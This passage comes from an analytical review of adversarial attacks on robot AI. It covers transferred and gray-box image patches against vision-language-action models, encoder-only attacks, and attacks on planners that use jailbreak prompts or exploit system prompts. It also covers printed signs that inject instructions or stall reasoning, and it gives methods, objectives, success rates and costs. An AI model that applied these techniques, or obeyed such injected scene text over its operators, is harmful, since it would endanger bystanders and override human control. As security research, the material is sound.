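| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 49.25% | 50.00% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26.00% |

On LaWAM, another world-action model, success fell from 99.00% to 41.75% with the RMS patch and to 36.75% with the cosine patch. With a random patch in the same place, success was 92.25%, so the attack success rates, corrected for the random patch's effect, are 55% and 60%.

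The attack did no better on FastWAM, its own surrogate, than on π0. After correction for the effect of a random patch, it succeeded 43% to 48% of the time on FastWAM and 66% to 68% on π0. A random patch already caused many failures on FastWAM, and on the Spatial suite the robot completed slightly more tasks with the RMS patch (58%) than with the random one (55%). The search maximized a change inside the network, which only roughly predicts whether the robot fails. The white-box figure is therefore a poor estimate of the worst case, and the transfer figures partly reflect how fragile each victim model is.

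Placement was at least as important as the pattern. When the researchers moved the cosine patch to three other places on the table, LaWAM succeeded in 81% to 91% of rollouts. An attacker who wants the stronger effect has to know which object the robot will handle and place a large square patch under it beforehand.

An attacker can also use the patch's position to choose which object the robot mishandles, but not whether the robot drops it, misses it or pushes it away. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object. The robots completed 10 of 300 rollouts with the RMS patch and 7 of 300 with the cosine patch. In 87% to 90% of the failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. The researchers report that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for that test.

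Their comparison with UPA-RFAS shows how much a transfer rate depends on the setup. They recomputed that attack on FastWAM and placed the patch under the object, which cut π0's success to 49%. In the original tests, with OpenVLA as the surrogate and the patch away from the objects, π0 still succeeded at least 83% of the time. The surrogate, placement and size all changed, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

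### A surrogate learned from demonstrations

An attacker who can't find a suitable public model may be able to train one. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start with recordings of a robot performing its task safely. They attack controllers trained by trial and error to do a task within safety limits, rather than VLAs.

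The attacker builds three models from the recordings and their own practice runs in a matching environment. The surrogate chooses an action from an observation, a second model predicts the next observation, and a score indicates how far that prediction departs from safe behavior. At each step, the attacker solves

maximize over δ: C( D( o, S(o + δ) ) )

where o is the current observation, δ a small change to it, S the surrogate, D the prediction model and C the score. The attacker then sends the altered observation to the real controller. Unlike a printed patch, the disturbance changes at every step.

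The physical test used a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its controller received 128 numbers from a network that compresses the camera image, along with the robot's speed and turning rate. The attacker changed these values directly, not through the camera. To do this on a real robot, an attacker would already need control of its perception pipeline, and presumably also recordings in the same 128-number code.

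| Largest change to each input | How the attacker chose the change | Drives that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | At random | 0 of 5 |
| 0.1 | With the surrogate's gradients | 17 of 19 |
| 0.1 | With the victim's gradients | 5 of 5 |
| 0.2 | At random | 0 of 9 |
| 0.2 | With the victim's gradients | 9 of 9 |

The fair comparison for the surrogate's 17 of 19 is the victim's 5 of 5, because the victim's 9 of 9 came from tests that allowed disturbances twice as large. The victim's gradients also produced more violations and lost driving time (82% of each drive, compared with 65%), but a difference that large could easily arise by chance in so few drives.

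The attack's goal made a bigger difference. With the same surrogate, two attacks that only tried to change the robot's action drove it off the track in 10 of 25 attempts. One of these succeeded in all 5 attempts when it used the victim's gradients, so it relied much more on having the real model. An attack that used the victim's own estimate of future safety costs succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, despite its privileged access.

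The attacker doesn't need recordings of the victim. When Fan and colleagues repeated the attack in simulation with recordings of other controllers doing the same task, the median damage was almost unchanged. The attack did more damage than random disturbances in 12 of 15 simulated conditions and less in the other three, most of which used smaller disturbances.

### An object that attracts the gripper

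Lee and colleagues used gradients to design a texture for a mustard bottle, aiming to make a robot's gripper move to the bottle instead of a can of tomato soup. Because the texture wraps around a solid object, it is visible from more angles than a flat patch would be. The surrogate was ResNet18, a small image network, trained to reach the can. The victims did the same task with networks the attacker had not used.

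| Network | Gripper went to the bottle | Gripper failed to reach the can |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, surrogate | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| ResNet34 | 71.2% | 78.3% |
| VGG16 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 56.7% | 70.3% |

The tests used only starting positions from which the robot could normally succeed. Lee and colleagues don't report a test with an ordinary bottle, but another of their experiments partly makes up for this. When they designed the texture only to disturb the robot, not to attract it, the gripper went to the bottle in fewer than 0.1% of attempts and failed to reach the can in 15%. Evidently, an odd color alone doesn't attract this gripper to the bottle.

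Lee and colleagues also made real cubes and cylinders with adversarial textures and tested them on a Fetch robot in two scenes, with 30 trials for each shape in each scene. The gripper went to the adversarial object in 50% to 73% of trials and failed to reach its target in 60% to 77%. This is good evidence that textures developed in simulation still work on a real camera. They present this test as separate from their tests on unseen networks, so it doesn't show that a black-box attacker would do as well. Testing a plain cube and cylinder too would have made the result more convincing.

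### What the attacker saves and loses

DURA's black-box version and SEBA each needed hundreds of thousands of queries, but the transferred patches needed none. The attacker still needs computing power, but can run the computation in private for as long as they like. Lee and colleagues made their texture in about five hours on a consumer graphics card.

Whether a transferred patch is cheaper than one found through queries depends on which model the robots run. In the earlier cost example, placing each patch costs $50, and a patch found through queries costs $130 per disrupted robot across a fleet. If VLA-Hijack's corrected simulation rates held in practice, a transferred patch would cost about $70 per disrupted robot on a fleet running UniVLA and about $390 on one running CronusVLA, ignoring the cost of computing it. An attacker who makes no queries and doesn't know which model the robots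 run can't tell which cost to expect.

Attackers could reduce this uncertainty by testing the patch on several other public models before using it. They could also put up one patch, watch the robot and try a different one if nothing happens. This is a form of querying, but it might take only a handful of attempts instead of thousands.

Control over the robot's action is harder to transfer than failure. On ResNet18, almost all the robots that missed the can went to the bottle, but on Inception-v3 about one in five did something else. Moving from one wrist camera to a stereo pair also reduced the share of attempts in which the gripper went to the bottle, from 79% to 63%, while the overall failure rate barely changed. An attacker who wants the arm to reach a particular place therefore has more reason to seek information about the victim itself than one who only wants to stop a production line.

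## Gray-box attacks with partial knowledge

A gray-box attacker has some information about the target robot. They may have the weights of its vision encoder, know which public model its developers started from, or have read its system prompt or API documentation. An attacker who works only with a surrogate model learns nothing about the target, so they can't tell in advance whether a patch will stop the robot or have no effect.

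### From altered features to a wrong movement

A VLA's language model receives the camera picture only as features, the rows of numbers that the vision encoder and projector compute from it. In training, the model learned to turn the features of ordinary scenes into sensible movements. If an attacker pushes the features far enough from those of ordinary scenes, the movement will probably go wrong, even if the attacker knows nothing about the part of the network that computes the movement.

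Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, built an attack on this principle. Their attacker has the weights of OpenVLA's encoder and projector but not those of its language model. For each camera picture x, the attacker looks for a small change δ that maximizes

1 − cos( g(E(x + δ)), g(E(x)) )

where E is the encoder, g the projector and cos the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two rows of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the normal features were (1, 0) and the altered ones (0.6, 0.8), the cosine would be 0.6 and the score 0.4.

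When the image is unchanged, the score is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. The same problem made π0 look resistant to bit flips. ADVLA starts from slight random noise, which gives the search a nonzero gradient to follow.

In ADVLA, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the features but not how the features affect the robot's movement. The attack can therefore make the robot fail, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong movement the robot makes.

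### What the victim's own encoder is worth

Zhang and colleagues let ADVLA change each color value by at most 1.6% of the brightness range. After six search steps per image, OpenVLA failed every rollout in all four LIBERO suites. It failed 25% of rollouts when random noise replaced the computed change and 24% with no change. A white-box patch by Taowen Wang's group also caused a 100% failure rate, so on this measure, lacking access to the language model did not weaken the attack.

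The effect depends strongly on the size of the change. With half the allowed change and only two steps, the failure rate was 39%, which gives an attack success rate of 20% after correction for random noise. How much of the picture is changed matters much less. The robot still failed every time when the attacker changed only the tenth of the picture with the highest encoder attention, usually around the robot's arm.

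Zhang and colleagues emphasize speed. Each step of ADVLA takes about 0.06 seconds on a high-end graphics card, while one of the older patches takes about 15 hours to make. But a finished patch needs no further computation, while ADVLA has to start again with every picture. Six steps take 0.36 seconds, about twice as long as OpenVLA normally needs for a whole decision, so the attack would slow the robot to roughly two decisions a second. After about 150,000 pictures, or seven hours at the robot's normal rate, ADVLA would have used more computing time than the patch. The attacker also has to replace every picture on its way from the camera to the model. ADVLA therefore requires less knowledge than a white-box patch attack, but much more access than sticking a patch on a cabinet.

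A patch can exploit the same knowledge. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe EDPA, which needs only the victim's encoders. It pushes the features of the patched picture away from those of the clean picture and also disturbs the match between the picture's features and the words of the instruction. The table shows average failure rates in simulation, with the last column corrected for random noise:

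| Victim | No patch | Random noise | EDPA | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 59% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 33% |

On OpenVLA, two white-box patches of the same size averaged 97%, slightly less than EDPA. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 each use a second camera on the wrist, and Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each camera's image. A single printed patch couldn't reproduce that, so the figures for those two models may overstate what a physical attacker would achieve.

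EDPA's patches also look like robot arms, although its calculation doesn't refer to arms or movements. This suggests the resemblance comes from the encoder. Xu and colleagues suspect that encoders overfit to the arm because it takes up a large part of nearly every training picture.

### A case where the full weights help

OpenVLA fails so easily that it can't show much difference between one strong attack and another. Xu and colleagues made it harder to disturb by training its encoder to give patched pictures nearly the same features as clean ones. Average failure rates then separated:

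| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| White-box, largest error | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| White-box, wrong direction | 97.4% | 61.4% |

After correction for random noise, EDPA succeeded in 53% of cases on the retrained encoder. The white-box patch designed to make the movement as wrong as possible succeeded in 70%, and the other white-box patch in 47%. In this test, access to the full weights gave an advantage over EDPA only when the patch was trained with the first of these two losses.

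One possible reason is that the defense keeps the features close to normal overall, which is what EDPA tries to prevent. A white-box attacker can look for the small remaining changes in the features that affect the movement most. If Xu and colleagues reused patches computed on the original encoder, though, all the figures in the last column are probably too low, and an attacker with the retrained encoder could do better.

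### Who would have only the encoder

OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are all public, so anyone who can download their encoders can also download the rest of each model and would have no reason to use only the encoder. These experiments measure how much damage an attacker can do with the encoder alone, but the gray-box restriction is artificial for these models.

A real attacker would have partial knowledge if a company put a public encoder, unchanged, into a private system. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* considers this kind of knowledge especially relevant because developers often combine reusable open components with proprietary ones. It also describes how Liu and Zhang attacked the component itself by planting a backdoor in a vision encoder. The backdoor caused errors in the language models built on that encoder, though Liu and Zhang had never touched those models.

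Encoders are attractive targets in general. *PA-Attack* (2026), which attacks vision-language models rather than robots, notes that many such models combine the same encoder with different language models. The encoder also usually has far fewer weights than the language model, which makes the search for an attack faster. The paper finds that existing gray-box methods have trouble disrupting a model across different tasks when limited to few steps and small changes.

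For a VLA, which case applies depends on whether robot training changed the encoder. If it did, the public copy is the ancestor model's encoder, which only approximates the one the robot uses.

### Hiding one object from a planner

*ADVEDM* (2025) argues that an unchanged encoder is normal in another kind of robot, one that uses a vision-language model to write a plan from an image. Developers fine-tune the language model on their own data, which keeps that model private, but they usually use the encoder as published.

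Pushing all the features away from normal works poorly on a robot with a planner. A VLA turns any features into some movement, but a planner may detect that the image no longer fits its task. In one driving example, an older attack made the model describe a plate of fruit and a cat. The model then classified the scene as unrelated to a road and made no decision.

The encoder offers a more precise method because its developers trained it together with a text encoder, so that a picture of a cup and the word "cup" produce similar features. The attacker can use this to measure how strongly each region of the picture suggests a cup. To hide the cup, ADVEDM takes four steps:

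1. Compare the features of every region with those of the word "cup" and mark the closest matches.
2. Alter the picture so that its overall features move away from the word.
3. Make the marked regions produce nearly the same features as blank ones.
4. Keep the features of all other regions close to their original values.

A second version adds an object. It uses a separate picture of that object and makes a region of background produce similar features.

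In a test with ordinary photographs, one version of ADVEDM removed an object from the model's description 76.8% of the time, and the other added one 70.2% of the time. Three older attacks did about as well, at 74% to 85%, but they kept less than a fifth of the other objects in the description, while ADVEDM kept about two-thirds. This made a large difference when the models had to make decisions. In two sets of driving scenes, ADVEDM produced the intended wrong decision in 72% to 81% of cases, compared with 14% to 20% for the older attacks.

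The robot test used 100 photographs of objects on a desk and four models, one of them designed to control robots. Hiding an object succeeded in 68.8% of cases and adding one in 64.5%. When the plan was to put a toy figure on a triangle, hiding the triangle made the model stop and wait for instructions, and adding a cup made it put the figure in the cup. A real robot arm carried out some of the plans.

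These rates don't control for mistakes the models make on unaltered pictures. The attacker has to intercept the digital picture to change it, which ADVEDM acknowledges makes the method less flexible. The older attacks' low scores also depend on the attacker's goal. An attack counts as failed here if the planner reports an error and stops, but that result would suit an attacker who only wanted to halt a production line.

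### The drop from gray-box to black-box

ADVEDM reports that success at hiding and adding an object falls by "approximately 20% and 30%", respectively, when the attacker no longer has the victim's encoder. The first figure is in percentage points, since the rate for hiding an object fell from 76.8% to 57.7%, a drop of 19 points or a quarter of the original rate. If the 30% is also in percentage points, the rate for adding an object fell from about 70% to 40%.

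These drops do not measure how much knowing the encoder helps, because the two attacks also had different victims. The gray-box attack targeted five open models, while the black-box attack targeted the commercial models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. The black-box attacker used four public encoders as surrogates and could change each color value twice as much. The larger limit probably helped the attacker, and the commercial models may have been harder to fool. The models described photographs in both tests, so neither drop was measured on a robot.

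The limits on how much an attack can change the image may be as informative as the success rates. In *PA-Attack*'s comparison, a black-box attack is allowed to change each color value eight times as much as the gray-box attacks are. An attacker without the encoder may keep much of the success rate by making a more visible change.

### Knowing only the ancestor

Attackers can often identify an ancestor model much more easily than they can obtain the robot's own weights, since developers may name the ancestor in a paper. Pang and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps an attacker who has no surrogate VLA.

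The paper calls this attack black-box, but it counts as gray-box here because the attacker knows exactly the parts of the victim model that fine-tuning left unchanged.

One of the attack's two parts disturbs the features that the projector passes to the language model. For every position in the picture, it lowers the similarity between the patched and clean features. It also pushes each position's patched features to resemble the clean features of other positions more than its own, which scrambles the information about where things are. The patch covers only 5% of the picture, but the score includes all positions, so the search favors patches whose effects spread.

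The other part tries to erase the objects named in the instruction. A language model ends with a table that has a row of numbers for each word, and it normally scores possible next words by multiplying its final internal values by these rows. Pang and colleagues apply the table partway through the network, at the positions that hold the picture:

evidence for "bowl" at position i = hᵢ · w

Here hᵢ is the network's internal state at that position and w is the row for "bowl". A high value suggests that the network has detected a bowl there. The attack lowers these values for the object, its attributes and its location. The full method starts with the first part and adds the second once the features are disturbed enough. On OpenVLA's Spatial suite, the robot succeeded in 39% of rollouts with this schedule, compared with 47% when both parts ran from the start.

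The table shows average success rates in LIBERO. The ancestor is Prismatic-7B for OpenVLA and UniVLA, and PaliGemma-3B for π0.5.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Gray square | 48.2% | 74.4% | 94.4% |
| Random noise | 49.0% | 67.6% | 94.6% |
| Full method, LIBERO pictures | 33.2% | 46.0% | 93.6% |
| Full method, real-world pictures | 32.9% | 46.9% | 93.2% |

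The attack using LIBERO pictures eliminated about half of the successes that OpenVLA and UniVLA had with no patch. But much of that loss also occurred with a gray square or random noise. The attack success rate, corrected for whichever of these two did more damage, is 31% on OpenVLA, 32% on UniVLA and 1% on π0.5.

The attacker needed to know the victim's base model more than its surroundings. Patches computed from real-world recordings did about as well in the simulator as those computed from LIBERO, so the attacker didn't need pictures of the victim's surroundings. A patch computed once could also be used against robots from several companies if they all started from the same base model.

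Pang and colleagues conclude that the attack adds most on the Spatial suite, where the robot must locate objects precisely, and least on the Long suite. On OpenVLA, it lowered success by 27 percentage points more than random noise did on Spatial and by 8 points more on Long. However, OpenVLA completed only 21.5% of the Long tasks with random noise, so the attack could not have lowered success there by more than another 21.5 points. As a share of the success rate with random noise, the extra drop is 41% on Spatial and 39% on Long, and the smallest is 23% on the Goal suite. The link between the attack's effect and precise location is therefore weaker than the percentage-point drops suggest.

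The patch didn't have to change individual movements very much. In the Spatial suite, Pang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.48 between normal and disturbed movements with their patch, and 0.52 with random noise. On their scale, that means the patch moved the arm only about 12% further from its normal movement than noise did. Yet the failure rate rose from 34% to 61%, presumably because small errors build up over a rollout.

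All these results come from simulation. The tests outside it used still photographs, not physical robots.

### Why the attack failed on π0.5

Pang and colleagues give two possible reasons why the attack had almost no effect on π0.5. The model was built on PaliGemma, but its training changed a large share of the weights, so features that disturb PaliGemma may no longer disturb the robot. π0.5 also generates movements by flow matching, which refines them repeatedly and may smooth out a disturbance before it reaches the arm.

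No experiment separates the two, but other results suggest that smoothing is not a complete explanation. π0 also uses flow matching, and EDPA still succeeded against it in 33% of cases when the attacker had its actual encoder. A patch computed on FastWAM, an unrelated world-action model, did even more damage to π0 when researchers put the patch under the object the robot had to pick up.

Another result fits neither explanation well. Pang and colleagues tried a white-box patch computed on OpenVLA, which has a different ancestor, and it cut π0.5's success to 83%. The corrected rate is 12%, which is low but much higher than the rate for the patch from the correct ancestor. If π0.5 smoothed out visual disturbances, this patch should have failed too. Perhaps a loss based on movements exposes weaknesses that many robots share but that a vision-language model without robot training doesn't have.

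π0.5 may also just be less easily distracted. A gray square cost it 2 percentage points, compared with 21 for OpenVLA, and its second camera gives it another view of the scene. The most useful missing test would run the same attack on π0.5's own encoder. If it succeeded, the changed features would be the likely reason for the original failure. If it failed again, the explanation would have to lie later in the network or in the robot's general resistance to clutter.

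### Asking for actions the robot can perform

An attacker can use a system prompt or API description to learn what the robot can do and what its control software will accept, but not to compute an adversarial patch.

That matters because, as Huang and colleagues report, role-playing prompts and automatically optimized text often produce plans that a robot can't execute.

The difficulty grows with the length of the plan. As a hypothetical example, if an attacker's request leads to six function calls, and each has an independent 80% chance of being valid, the whole plan will run only about 26% of the time. At 99% per call, it will run about 94% of the time. Knowing the function list could therefore matter more for a long task than for a simple command to move forward.

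The attacker can also phrase the request to match the robot's functions. A robot with no function for guarding a door may still have functions for going to a place and waiting there. An attacker who knows this can ask for those two actions, and neither looks harmful by itself.

An attacker who knows both the system prompt and the language model can test requests without going near the robot, by giving the same prompt to the same model through its public API. Robey and colleagues did this after recovering the Go2's prompt. Testing helps because planners can be sensitive to wording. Huang and colleagues give the example of "Pick up the red ball from the table" and "Grab the red ball off the table", which mean the same thing but may lead to different behavior.

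An attacker also benefits from knowing which part of the reply the robot executes. Huang and colleagues describe BadRobot, a study of jailbreaks in which a model could refuse a request in words and still write the commands to carry it out. Without knowing how the software reads the reply, an attacker who heard the refusal would give up on an attempt that might have worked.

The size of the gain is uncertain, because the comparison of PAIR and RoboPAIR on the Go2 changed more than the attacker's knowledge of the API. Testing the same attacker and tools with and without the function list would show how much that knowledge helps, and would be easy to do offline.

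### Manuals, apps and firmware

Huang and colleagues name public APIs and reverse engineering as the ways to get partial knowledge, but don't estimate how much effort either requires. Documentation should be the easiest source, because a company that wants customers to program its robot has to tell them which functions it offers, and an attacker can read the same manual.

Reverse engineering means working out how a product operates by examining it. A robot's phone app contains the commands it sends, which may include some that the manual leaves out. Firmware, the software stored on the robot, can contain more, including the system prompt, the names of models and the rules for checking commands. If the model runs on board, the firmware may even include its weights, and an attacker who obtains them is no longer gray-box. If the planner runs on the company's servers, the prompt may never be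 on the robot.

"Reverse engineering" is too broad a term for judging whether an attack is feasible, because reading an app might take an afternoon, while encrypted firmware could defeat most attackers. AI tools that read and explain code could plausibly make reverse engineering easier, but their results on ordinary software wouldn't show how much they help an attacker get past a robot's encryption or locked hardware.

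As with stolen weights, the attacker needs to do this work only once per robot model, so it adds little effort per target across a large fleet.

How long the knowledge stays useful also varies. A company can rewrite a system prompt in its next update. Changing the function list is harder because other software depends on it, and replacing the ancestor model means retraining the VLA. An attacker who knows only the ancestor model has less information, but it will probably stay correct for longer.

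### Strength and feasibility together

Huang and colleagues claim that a gray-box attacker is both considerably strong and feasible in practice. The OpenVLA results allow a rough test of the claim about strength, because they cover patches of the same size made with different amounts of knowledge. Pang and colleagues also computed their patch on two models that OpenVLA doesn't descend from. LLaVA-1.5 shares OpenVLA's language model family but not its vision encoder, while PaliGemma has a different language model and an encoder related to only half of OpenVLA's.

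| What the attacker has | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| PaliGemma, wrong ancestor | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, wrong ancestor | 9% |
| Prismatic-7B, correct ancestor | 31% |
| OpenVLA's own encoders (EDPA) | 100% |
| All of OpenVLA's weights | 95% |

The ancestor figures use a gray square as the control, while the other two use random noise, and the attacks also differ. Still, the largest gain comes from having the victim's own encoder instead of the ancestor's. Pang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by recomputing EDPA on the ancestor. OpenVLA succeeded in 46.2% of rollouts with the resulting patch and 48.2% with a gray square, a corrected rate of only 4%. When Xu and colleagues computed EDPA on OpenVLA's own encoder, OpenVLA never succeeded. The two tests also differed in search length and possibly in patch placement, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

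For patches on VLAs, the stronger gray-box attack is the less feasible one. An attacker with the victim's encoder can mount a very strong attack, but will often have the other weights too. The ancestor is easy to get and gives a moderate attack on some robots and almost none on others. Guessing the ancestor wrongly removes most of the benefit. If four candidates were equally likely and only the right one worked, with a 31% success rate, a single guess would give an expected success rate of about 8%.

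Partial knowledge also does little to help an attacker make a VLA perform one exact movement. ADVLA, EDPA and the ancestor attack all disturb features without calculating which movement will result. ADVEDM gives the attacker more control, but only over which objects a planner perceives, not over how it responds to them.

A planner built on an unchanged public encoder comes closest to the combination Huang and colleagues describe. The attacker can legally download the encoder and doesn't need the private language model. In tests on desk scenes, this kind of attack changed the plan about two-thirds of the time. But the attacker also needs access to the link between the camera and the model, which the public encoder doesn't provide.

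Huang and colleagues discuss attacks on a planner's reasoning, where the relevant knowledge is usually the system prompt and the API. That knowledge seems feasible to get and clearly useful for producing valid commands. But it may add little to the success rate on a robot that is already easy to jailbreak, such as the Go2, where a fixed follow-up message nearly always worked.

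## Written signs and altered camera images

A person who knows nothing about a robot's model can still attack it by leaving a written instruction where the robot's camera will see it. Planners built on vision-language models read text in the scene because robots may need to read labels, door numbers and road signs. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection because the instruction reaches the model through the scene instead of from the user.

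If such notes work well and take little searching to write, they count against Huang and colleagues' view that uninformed attackers are often weaker.

### Twenty notes beside three baskets

The simplest test used printed notes that people had worded by hand. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design placed a note below red, green and blue baskets and photographed the table from above. They asked three models to put a fruit in the blue basket, and each model chose an item and a basket. An attack succeeded only if the model made the choice the note called for, so these were targeted attacks.

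They wrote five notes of each of four types. Some looked like ordinary labels, some gave a new sorting rule, some contradicted the command, and some claimed the authority of the system, the operator or a safety procedure. As a control, another note wished the reader a nice day. The table shows how often each type succeeded, averaged over three wordings of the command:

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
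|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| Contradiction | 29% | 35% | 7% |
| Claim of authority | 72% | 70% | 11% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Harmless note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The harmless note never sent a fruit to the wrong basket, so these rates need no correction.

Samarakoon and colleagues do not report searching for effective wording, either by querying the victim models or by testing on a surrogate. The attacker must know the task, since many of the notes name a basket by its color, but anyone who can see the table can learn that. An attacker who picked one of the 20 notes at random would expect to succeed at the overall rates, while one who guessed that official-sounding notices work best would expect about 70% success on GPT-4o and Gemini.

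Knowing how the operator words commands would also help an attacker. The note's new sorting rules never worked when the command only named the basket. When the command stated its own sorting rule, they worked 38% of the time on Gemini, 20% on GPT-4o and 6% on Qwen. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives the note something to overwrite.

No robot moved in any of the study's 5,670 trials, which used only 63 photographs. The study ran each combination of photograph, command and model ten times at the setting that makes a model's answers least random, so many trials were nearly identical. The result for each type depends on five notes, and other notes might have done better.

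### Reading a note and obeying it

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation of its choice mentioned the note. These models read the note and gave it priority over the operator's command.

Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention rather than better judgment. They write that Qwen complies 100% of the time when it mentions the note, but their own figures contradict this. The notes succeeded in about 90 of Qwen's 1,800 trials, and in 20.2% of the failures, or about 345 trials, Qwen mentioned the note and rejected it. Qwen therefore overlooked most of the notes, but it obeyed only about 21% of those it mentioned, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. The 100% is the share of successful attacks in which Qwen mentioned the note.

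Simple defenses worked well. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate by 75% on GPT-4o and by 99% on Gemini. Covering all the text in the image before the model processed it stopped every attack, but a robot that can't read labels would have trouble fetching the right medicine.

### Searching for the words and colors

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed their signs by trial and error, extending PAIR's loop from chat messages to pictures. A language model proposes a short phrase, and a program pastes it as a sign into a set of pictures. The victim model responds to each picture, and the results guide the next phrase. Once the loop has collected ten phrases, a second search tries combinations of phrase and color, keeps the most successful and samples more like them. The finished sign has to work across many pictures.

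They tested three tasks. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the driving task, a system called DriveLM used six camera pictures to choose an action for a car. In the tracking task, a drone system called CloudTrack had to recognize a particular police car. Each task ran with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted:

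| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 68.1% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Driving | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Tracking | 0% | 95.5% | 14.5% | 92.5% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 72.75% for landing with GPT-4o. After correction for the answers the models gave with no sign, the driving attack succeeded 81% of the time on GPT-4o but only 36% on InternVL.

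These rates are for answers to still images with digitally added signs. The landing images came from a simulator and the driving images from recordings of real streets. The headline of The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* refers to steering toward pedestrians, which is what DriveLM's answers would mean on a road, but the tests did not use a full-size car.

Two further tests came closer to a working robot. In a simulator, the drone flew and chose to land on a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs with the sign and never without it, though every run replayed the same flight path. Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car that had another vehicle in its way. GPT-4o decided to drive on in 88% of cases with the sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL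 did so in 54% and 42% of cases, respectively, compared with 17% without a sign. The control scenes had no sign, so they don't show what effect a harmless sign would have had.

### What the search and the weights added

Burbano and colleagues call their attack black-box, but it is gray-box under the definitions used here because the attacker knows the victim's system prompt, which they say product documentation often discloses. The attacker can also query the victim model. Burbano and colleagues don't report the total number of queries, but they kept the list to ten phrases partly to keep that number down. Testing ten phrases on a hypothetical 20 pictures would take 200 queries, and the color search would add more.

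An older method, SceneTAP, has a model write a sign for one picture in a single attempt, without feedback, so comparing it with CHAI helps show how much feedback improves the attack. On GPT-4o, SceneTAP succeeded in 6% of landing cases, 56% of driving cases and 77% of tracking cases. The Decoder reports that CHAI was up to ten times as effective, but that ratio comes from the landing task. In the tracking task, trial and error improved on signs that already worked most of the time.

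The choice of words mattered more than the colors. When the colors were optimized but the phrase was poorly chosen, GPT-4o picked the wrong roof 6% of the time and the wrong car 0% of the time. CHAI's phrases in plain colors succeeded in 25.5% of landing cases and 87% of tracking cases. Optimizing the colors as well raised these rates to 73% and 92%. But the plain-color rates seem to be averages over all ten phrases, while the full method keeps the best one, so some of the improvement probably came from choosing the phrase.

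Knowing the exact camera view helped only while the view stayed the same. A landing sign designed for a single picture worked 84% of the time on that picture and 48% on new ones. A general sign, designed using multiple pictures, worked 73% of the time on those pictures and 71% on new ones.

Burbano and colleagues used InternVL's weights to compute gradients for adjusting a sign's colors, position, size and angle, but the attack performed essentially the same as with queries alone. They didn't use the gradients to choose the sign's words, which mattered most. They also computed an ordinary adversarial patch using the weights of LLaVA, another public model. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture made the model choose the wrong roof 10% of the time, and one covering 64% did so 40% of the time.

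The LLaVA result is weak evidence that signs generally work better than patches. The test attacked a different model, and the patch search targeted only the final answer, although the model writes out several steps of reasoning first. Altered images can also work, as in ADVEDM, where they changed planners' decisions about two-thirds of the time. Still, access to the model's weights may help very little if an attacker can already write an effective sign.

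### Signs that make a robot reason too long

A sign can also delay a decision without changing it. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the time this takes grows with the length of the text. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, designed signs that keep a model writing by combining several demanding tasks that conflict with one another. (Qiang Han's group is not the group that made DURA.)

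The search used a surrogate model, Gemma3-27B. It first tested 1,500 candidate sentences, then used a genetic algorithm to recombine parts of the best ones over 15 generations. Waiting for every long reply would have been very slow, so the search scored each candidate on the first 32 tokens, or pieces of words, in the model's reply. These scores predicted the ranking of the full delays fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. The settings imply about 15,000 of these short checks, plus 3,000 full replies, half of them only for analysis. DURA's black-box version used more than ten times as many queries.

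The table shows how many times longer the models took with a sign in view:

| Model | Four signs, 3,000 road pictures | One printed sign, real camera |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3, surrogate | 2.25 to 6.96 | 2.03 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81 to 3.11 | 2.06 |
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 | 4.74 |

The slowdown of nearly seven times was measured on Gemma3, the same model used in the search, with new pictures. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* incorrectly describes the victim as a closely related model. Only the results on Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL test an attacker who has never queried the victim. On those models, the signs made decisions take between 1.15 and 3.11 times as long.

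With a printed sign, Kimi-VL slowed down most and Gemma3 least, the reverse of the order with digital signs. The printed-sign test used one office scene, three repetitions and a stationary robot, so the 4.74 figure may not be typical.

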